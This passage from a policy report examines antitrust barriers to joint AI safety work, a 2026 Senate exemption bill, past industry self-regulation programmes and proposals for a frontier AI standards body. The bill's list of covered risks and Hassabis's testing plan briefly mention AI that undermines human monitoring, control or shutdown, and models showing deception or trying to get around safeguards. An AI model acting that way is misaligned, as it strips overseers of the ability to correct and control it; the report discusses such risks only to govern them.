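### Is the law a convenient excuse?

Labs may be using competition law as an excuse not to cooperate, since it lets them support joint safety work in public without giving anything up. No lab had asked the Justice Department for a meeting by 17 September, which fits this suspicion. This is weak evidence if the labs only began to want a waiver that month, but they had complained about legal uncertainty for years and could have used the business review procedure at any point. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached both Congress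 and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

Antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle. If it were, labs would put the most resources into the arrangements that carry the least legal risk. Joint research funds carry very little, yet the AI Safety Fund has stayed small. Lending staff to a research project is also fairly safe, but the labs keep their researchers apart. Meanwhile, they have tested each other's models and reached the Forum's information-sharing agreement without any exemption.

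Antitrust law therefore explains little about why labs pool so little money, compute and staff. It explains much better why they have no joint plan against distillation and no binding agreement on release dates. It probably also slows ordinary contact between researchers. A busy engineer may not bother to warn a rival about a flaw if the company's lawyers have to approve the message first, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

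### The bill in Congress

The most developed attempt to remove the legal risk is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. It covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security
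- AI that substantially helps somebody develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- AI that disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health
- AI that substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
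- AI that is vulnerable to unauthorised access, if that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The bill leaves out many ordinary safety problems. For instance, it would not protect labs that pooled evidence on how chatbots respond to suicidal users.

For the six risks, two or more organisations could exchange information or "assistance", which the bill defines to include software, hardware, data and personnel. They could therefore share chips and form joint teams, as well as warn each other about jailbreaks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. The July text explicitly protects such agreements, whereas an earlier version, which Latta offered as an amendment in June, protected exchanges of information for coordinating strategies to delay AI (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

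A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with a covered risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the activity to serve other purposes. This could be a problem for research that also improves a product. If two labs developed a way to make their agents obey shutdown commands and then advertised the agents as more reliable, a plaintiff could argue that the project had a substantial commercial purpose. The exemption is also only a defence, so a lab might have to hand over documents and go to trial before benefiting from it.

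Companies that receive information or assistance would need internal controls to keep staff from using it for other purposes. Before an agreed delay, the labs would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply, so they could act quickly in an emergency. But the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last, and because the notice would be secret, a start-up might never learn that the leading labs had agreed to one.

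The attorney general could ask a court to stop the labs if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) emphasises that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. In the bill, however, the explicit exclusion of these practices applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. For agreed delays, the main protection against a disguised cartel is the requirement that safety be their only purpose. Because of the ban on boycotts, labs that wanted to refuse service to the same suspected copiers would probably have to treat the refusal as a limit on the use of AI and notify the Justice Department first.

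The bill would do more than new guidelines could. Guidelines describe what federal officials intend to do, and private plaintiffs and states can ignore them. The bill's exemption would apply in private lawsuits, and its definition of antitrust law, borrowed from the 2015 act, includes state laws. Google supports the bill. John Connell, its head of government affairs, said the bill would provide "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

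### The bill's prospects

Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026), but its best chance of passing this year is as part of the annual defence bill. Claims Journal reported in September, citing a person familiar with the matter, that legislators had added it to that bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

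It is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the exemption. The Senate's bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed, and legislators were still negotiating at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Much of the recent argument has been about restrictions on chip exports to China. The same negotiations cover the extension of the 2015 cybersecurity act, so the labs could gain a new exemption this month or lose an existing one.

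If the AI exemption fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Schiff and Whitesides. Whitesides also co-chairs a new bipartisan group of House members who plan to write AI safety bills.

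## What happened when other industries pooled safety work?

An antitrust exemption would let AI labs combine more of their safety work, but they would still have to work out how to do it well. Companies in other industries have worked together to make dangerous operations safer, but they have also used joint work to avoid safety improvements. The programmes usually counted as successes come from nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. The usual warnings are a chemical industry code and two agreements between carmakers. The important questions in each case are what the companies pooled, who controlled it, who could punish a member, and how good the evidence is that it worked.

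### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident said the industry should set and police its own standards in addition to following the regulator's. That December, the American utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

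INPO pools staff on a scale that AI labs have never tried. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, described inspection teams of about 20 people. A third worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each team prepared for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site, and INPO inspected every site every two years. It also posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plants they came from.

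The utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own, and its board consists mainly of their chief executives. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $3.8 million for each of the 26 utilities. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue was about $500,000 per member.

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the 26 chief executives and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with top grades and would quickly consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO.

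However, INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has that authority. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters followed, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in March 1987. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO convened a panel that condemned the company's recovery plan and several top executives lost their jobs.

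The public cannot read INPO's reports. INPO officials argued that publication would make plant staff less candid. Similar concerns are likely one reason the Frontier Model Forum keeps its exchanges secret. GAO found that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. That was a small number compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but it kept some safety problems out of public view.

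Nuclear safety has improved greatly since the 1980s. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents, and thought INPO appeared to have helped. INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

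### Airlines that share flight data

The crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 in 1996 killed 340 people. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Industry and government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) later that year to pursue that goal.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, pilots' unions and government agencies. Its analysts study accidents, work out which changes would prevent the most deaths, and ask members to make them. According to a presentation by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, members' commitments are voluntary and the team decides by consensus.

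CAST lacks the FAA's power to ground an airline. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* describes how inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified. If an airline hasn't, inspectors may watch it more closely. An airline can therefore reject a CAST recommendation, but it would be unwise to ignore the risk behind it.

In 2007 the industry and the FAA added a shared data programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and crew reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes details that would identify an airline and analyses the data. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing a named rival's record, and the FAA generally cannot use the recorder data to punish the airline that volunteered it. By 2016 the programme had 45 airlines and drew on operators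 responsible for 99% of American commercial airline operations, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency (2016).

By the FAA's count, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE credits CAST with the whole fall, but that overstates CAST's role, because airlines were also replacing older aircraft and the FAA began requiring some important equipment, including systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. CAST had recommended those systems, so its effect is hard to separate from the FAA's.

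The shared flight data can't explain much of the fall. ASIAS's *History* dates the programme's charter to the autumn of 2007, when CAST was already reporting an 83% reduction. Data also helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In existing records covering about three years, federal investigators found more than 15,000 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other near the airport.

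### Oil companies that share emergency equipment

In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days because nobody had equipment ready to seal a well that deep. In July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, and committed $1 billion to start it, about 100 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

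The company's most important equipment is the capping stack, a set of valves that crews lower onto a blown-out well to shut off the oil or divert it to ships. An interim system was ready by February 2011. The company's chief executive, on loan from ExxonMobil, told Congress that the system could handle 60,000 barrels a day at depths up to 8,000 feet (Massey (2011), in *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*). By then the company had ten members, which had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 to 2009. Other companies could pay for access one well at a time.

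The members gave up little besides money to share this equipment. Sharing a capping stack reveals no trade secrets, and two companies are unlikely to need it in the same week. AI chips are harder to share because every lab wants them all the time.

The government also made free riding difficult. After the spill, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling and then required companies to show, before drilling, that they could contain a blowout. A company that paid for no containment system could not expect a permit. Massey testified that companies relying on the new system had begun to receive permits.

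Some smaller producers worried about the cost of the big companies' system and whether they could get access to it, so they joined a cheaper one run by Helix, an energy services company. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Cooperative Containment Groups* listed 13 members of Helix's group, none of which belonged to the big companies' group.

Most of the evidence of success is about readiness. In 2012, GAO's *Oil and Gas* concluded that the industry had become better at responding to a blowout, mainly by modifying existing technology. That July, the offshore safety regulator, BSEE (2012), began an exercise that required the company to lower its capping stack to the seabed. The company has not had to respond to a Gulf blowout as large as BP's since then.

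The oil spill commission was concerned that the companies had prepared for a repeat of the last disaster. Their system could not have contained the 1979 Ixtoc spill, when the rig collapsed on top of the well. The commission also feared that funding would shrink as memories faded, as research funding had at another joint industry body, founded after the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill. The joint company has at least kept its equipment. ExxonMobil's *The energy industry's joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* lists five capping stacks and two vessels for capturing oil.

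### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. They had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and they shared advice at workshops and meetings.

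The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently broke the rules, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

They asked whether members reduced toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report emissions. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

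King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit. A factory's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, measured in standard deviations. They were therefore comparing a small paint factory with other paint factories, after adjusting for size.

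Companies that joined polluted more than expected for their size and type of business. Their scores then improved by 0.045 less per year than those of non-members (standard error 0.014), after adjusting for their starting point and other differences. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Total emissions showed a similar pattern. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2.

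These results show no sign that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution, but they don't prove that it made members worse. When King and Lenox adjusted for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant, though that test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, and the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

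Economists later studied Responsible Care using data from 1988 to 2001, and tried to correct for the kinds of company that join. They found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that membership reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method.

From 2005, the association required outside certification, the obvious remedy for self-assessment. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but outside auditors clearly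 didn't improve the programme greatly.

### Carmakers that agreed to hold back

In the earliest case, American carmakers agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charging royalties, when smog was making people in Los Angeles ill. The carmakers' trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, ran the joint work.

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had used the arrangement to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices, and had agreed that no company would fit one before the others. According to the complaint, in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent companies, and the carmakers found that they could fit their own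 to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled that autumn without a fine or an admission of guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them, and it made them license their existing patents free of charge. The case never went to trial, so no court tested the allegations. But how quickly the carmakers met California's earlier deadline suggests that they had been holding back.

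Sharing patents for free probably made this easier. A company that invented a better device had to give it to its rivals, so it gained no advantage, and its success might lead regulators to require the device on every car. The companies had removed the private reward for research without agreeing on how much research each would do.

The German case is better documented. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler met regularly to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with a bigger tank can use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust better, or go longer between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and assured one another that none would compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million.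 Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting the others.

All the carmakers in the agreement had the technology to do better. The case was separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, and the fines did not depend on the cars breaking any pollution limit. The Commission did not have to measure how much extra pollution the agreement caused, so that amount is unknown.

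The same engineers had done useful work together, and the Commission told the companies which parts of it were acceptable. They could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop software for dosing it. None of this stopped a company from cleaning its exhaust better than its rivals. The equivalent for AI labs would be to share a test for dangerous abilities but leave each lab free to set a stricter limit than the others.

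### Which conditions separate them

A shared reputation explains why companies start joint programmes better than it explains whether the programmes work. Nash studied environmental codes in several American industries and found that they emerged where the public thought an industry lacked self-control or was inherently unsafe. Both the chemical and nuclear power industries fit that description. King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving public perceptions without fixing the underlying problem.

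Liability was strongest in nuclear power, where American law since 1975 has required every reactor owner to help pay if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The blogger Devanney argues that this rule made the owners insurers of one another and led them to create INPO. The rule probably helped, and it resembles the version of the two-lab game in which liability makes contributing worthwhile. But the utilities had been under it for more than three years before Three Mile Island and had not set up an INPO. Oil companies shared equipment without any such rule, and the law capped most of an operator's liability for spill damage, other than clean-up costs, at $75 million.

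The clearest difference between the cases is outside enforcement. The NRC could close a reactor, the FAA could ground an airline, and the Interior Department could refuse a drilling permit. No regulator enforced the Responsible Care codes. The carmakers did have regulators, but American carmakers allegedly misled theirs about what was possible, and German carmakers colluded over improvements that the law didn't require. King later reached a similar view, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes effective programmes as relying on impartial checks together with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The disappointing results of chemical certification suggest that checks do little unless failing them has serious consequences.

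A lobbying organisation that controls safety standards can weaken them, even when a regulator exists. For years the Interior Department adopted safety standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the oil spill commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level nearly every company could already meet. The commission urged oil companies to keep any new safety body separate from the institute, but in 2011 they set up their Center for Offshore Safety within it.

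Whether companies are local rivals seems to matter less than whether they compete on the thing they are pooling. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so an engineer could help another plant without losing their employer a customer. But airlines compete hard for passengers, and oil companies compete all over the world. They could still cooperate because few passengers choose a flight by its safety record, and drivers don't choose petrol by the quality of a company's capping stack. For carmakers, by contrast, exhaust cleaning was part of the product, since it added cost and took up space in the car.

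Another likely condition is that failures are easy to see and trace. People can easily find out whose plane crashed or whose well blew out, but hardly anyone can trace a day of bad air to one model of diesel car. This might also explain why Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, although that is a guess made after seeing the results.

### How far six cases can go

These cases are famous because of how they turned out, which makes them a poor sample. Dozens of forgotten joint programmes may have had an attentive regulator and still achieved nothing. A pattern could also easily appear by luck. If a condition has no effect on success but is present in three of the six cases, there is a 5% chance that those three are exactly the successes, because there are 20 ways to pick three cases from six. With four such conditions, the chance that at least one matches the successes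 exactly is about 19%, if they are independent.

The programmes were also evaluated differently. Most accounts of INPO and CAST compare accidents before and after the programme began, while King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members. Responsible Care looks like a failure by that comparison, but a before-and-after comparison would have made it look very successful, because the American chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% during the period they studied. INPO and CAST might look less impressive if they could be compared with non-members too.

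The cases therefore show what can happen better than they show how often it happens. Competitors can inspect each other's plants for decades without ruining their businesses, and a joint technical programme can hide an agreement to do less. The evidence for outside enforcement is stronger than six cases alone would suggest, because the Peach Bottom history and the drilling permits show how that enforcement worked.

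### What the AI industry has and lacks

AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. It has few leading companies, and they could easily afford a budget of $99 million. Their models also share many weaknesses, so one lab can often learn from another's near-miss. The Hugging Face breach gave the labs some experience of how one company's incident can hurt the others' reputations, but it was mild compared with Three Mile Island or Deepwater Horizon. INPO, CAST and the Marine Well Containment Company all began after disasters that their industries survived. If AI labs wait for a comparable disaster before pooling their safety work, they may find it harder to recover from.

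The most important missing condition is a regulator that can stop a lab from operating. In the United States, labs submit their models for government testing voluntarily, and no company needs a licence to train or sell one. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some power to restrict models, but nobody has shown that the Commission would use it to support a joint safety programme. Evaluators such as METR now work inside labs, somewhat as INPO's inspectors work inside nuclear plants, but insurers don't raise a lab's premiums after a bad report and regulators don't have to read it.

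AI labs also have no mutual insurance that would make OpenAI pay for an accident at Google. They compete worldwide, and some of their strongest rivals are in China, beyond the reach of American licensing. Much of their safety work also improves their products, so, like the carmakers, they are often asked to pool something they compete on. Near-miss reports and emergency procedures are more like flight data and capping stacks, so they are probably better places to start.

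Finally, outsiders would struggle to tell whether joint work had succeeded. Aviation has a count of deaths, and King and Lenox could use emissions data that the law required every sizeable factory to report. AI has no comparable record of accidents and near-misses. Public test results such as Gray Swan's are a start, but they measure how models behave in artificial situations. Without better data, an AI version of Responsible Care could run for years before anyone noticed that its members were doing no better than other labs.

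| Case | What companies pooled | Who controlled it | Who could punish a member | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Inspectors, operating experience, money | Utility chief executives | Peers and the insurer; the NRC could close a plant | Safety improved greatly, but there is no comparison group |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team, 1997, and ASIAS, 2007 | Accident analysis, later flight data | Industry and government, by consensus | The FAA | Fatality risk fell 83% in ten years, mostly before ASIAS; other causes contributed |
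| Marine Well Containment Company, 2010 | Emergency equipment, $1 billion | Member oil companies | The Interior Department, through drilling permits | Better prepared, but untested by a comparable blowout |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Management codes, advice | Chemical company executives | The trade association, which had expelled nobody by 2000 | No sign of lower pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
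| US carmakers, sued in 1969 | Patents, technical information | Carmakers' trade association | The Justice Department, for collusion | Alleged delay of pollution controls; settled without trial |
| German carmakers, fined in 2021 | Technical information on exhaust cleaning | The companies themselves | The European Commission, for collusion | Agreement not to exceed legal requirements; extra pollution unmeasured |

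## Could a joint or outside body hold the pooled resources?

AI labs could hand a shared fund or test centre to a separate body to run, much as American nuclear utilities lend inspectors to INPO. The main candidates are an industry association, a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-funded body that sets and enforces the industry's rules, often under government supervision), a government institute, and a public laboratory shared by several countries.

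| Holder | Who decides | Who pays | What it may see | Can it compel a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | What each member chooses to show | No |
| Self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA for brokers | A board of public and industry members, under a government supervisor | The firms it regulates | Any relevant records it demands | Yes, if the law makes membership compulsory |
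| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and officials | Taxpayers, sometimes with other donors | What labs agree to show | Not by itself |
| Shared public laboratory, such as CERN for physics | Member governments | Member governments | Its own work; company models only by agreement | No |

### Associations, institutes and a "CERN for AI"

The Frontier Model Forum would be the quickest option, because it already has staff, legal agreements and six paying members. But those members would keep control of anything they gave it. The four founders planned to decide the Forum's charter, governance and funding themselves, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. Google could stop contributing once its existing commitment ran out if it disliked how the Forum spent a much larger fund. The Forum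 also has no known power to make members show it their models.

A government institute is more neutral, which may be why OpenAI was willing to pay into the British-run Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both belong to government departments and rely on labs to volunteer models for testing.

Politics can disrupt a government institute, though. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. If a government applied that test widely, it would exclude many of the people best able to examine a frontier model.

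The US government has used export controls to force a lab to hold back models. In June 2026, an order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. After that, a lab might reasonably worry that anything it showed a government tester could lead to another order.

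A "CERN for AI" would be a government-owned research centre with its own chips and scientists. European governments founded the original CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, because large particle accelerators were too expensive for most countries to build alone. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council.

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different projects. In 2025, the European Commission applied it to computing centres where companies could train competitive models. Two years earlier, Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and other researchers had suggested something closer to pooled safety work, an international "AI Safety Project" with plenty of compute and access to companies' models by agreement.

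Such a laboratory could hold money, chips and staff in one place, which no joint body in AI does now. But physicists went to CERN because it had the best accelerators, whereas a public AI laboratory would probably start with far fewer chips than the companies it was meant to help. CERN's annual budget is roughly $1.5 billion, and Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone will reach about twice that every month. CERN's founding treaty also requires it to make its results generally available. A similar rule would be dangerous for an AI laboratory if it found a reliable way to get a model to design a virus. A public laboratory would therefore be most useful for basic research on small or open-weight models.

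### How FINRA polices brokers

Most recent discussion has been about self-regulation, and the usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private, non-profit corporation oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading, and its annual income exceeds $1 billion. Public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

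FINRA's power comes from federal law. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. FINRA can also demand records, question staff, impose fines, and suspend or bar individual brokers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024, an appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits the power that a private body can exercise alone. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need a similar check.

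Even with this supervision, critics have often accused FINRA of leniency. Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised it for favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", FINRA did not label any. The consultancy SLCG, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

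These complaints matter for AI because only a handful of firms would fund a frontier regulator. If one of 3,000 brokerages stopped paying, FINRA's budget would barely change. If three labs shared the cost of an AI body equally and one left, the body would lose a third of its budget. A legal requirement to pay would remove that threat, but a voluntary body wouldn't have that protection.

### Hassabis's proposal

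In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Industry would provide most of the funding, which he wanted to be substantial enough to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for the compute for large-scale tests. The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, and he told Axios that independent members should form a majority.

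The body would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and raise them as AI improved. Any organisation whose model met them would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it published its model weights. Developers of less capable models would be exempt.

At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The standards body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. US government agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that affect national security. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The labs would also work with the body to fix serious weaknesses found after release.

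Hassabis expected the body to write its early tests in consultation with the labs and update them perhaps every three months. Eventually it would write tests on its own and keep them from the labs, so that no lab could train a model to pass them. It would probably have to hold a copy of each model to keep the tests off the labs' servers. Nguyen and colleagues warned that access to every lab's unreleased models would make such a body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

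Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival labs and European officials, and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Altman and Musk called the proposal thoughtful, but the heads of the leading labs still disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Altman preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies.

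Critics thought the proposal too weak. Bengio told Kahn's readers, in effect, that a voluntary system might be a practical start, but only with a clear plan for making it mandatory. Thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* records an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares said Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. This is a little unfair, because Hassabis wanted failing models to be kept off the American market eventually, and his essay allowed the body to coordinate a slowdown among labs if necessary, though he did not explain how it would do so. A check before release would also come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models internally.

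### From a federal plan to SAFA

The White House appeared interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for a FINRA-style AI body under the SEC. Kahn described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, although Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading and the electricity grid. None of the laws behind these arrangements covers AI models, so the president could probably start a voluntary body on his own but would need Congress to make testing compulsory.

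In early August, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about its rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

By September the federal plan had stalled, and accounts of the reason differ. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blamed public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Both could be right, since the executives' objections may have weakened support among officials. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before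 the government did any more.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis has also publicly promoted the general idea.

The details come from anonymous sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies wanted to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Most later coverage repeats this report, so agreement among the articles is not independent confirmation. The better reports from late September describe only plans, and no launch was publicly known by early December,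 although an aggregator has described SAFA as already launched.

According to 李, a working group was discussing four functions for SAFA: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, working out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and certifying independent auditors. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The group had not decided who could join. Stan noted that reports did not explain how SAFA would enforce anything.

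The group was also considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. But 李 wrote that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list and that some might no longer be under consideration.

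The possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts with no connection to the labs. They included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an evaluator that SAFA might have to certify, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject extremely well, but SAFA would need rules about which decisions they could take part in.

### What SAFA would pool

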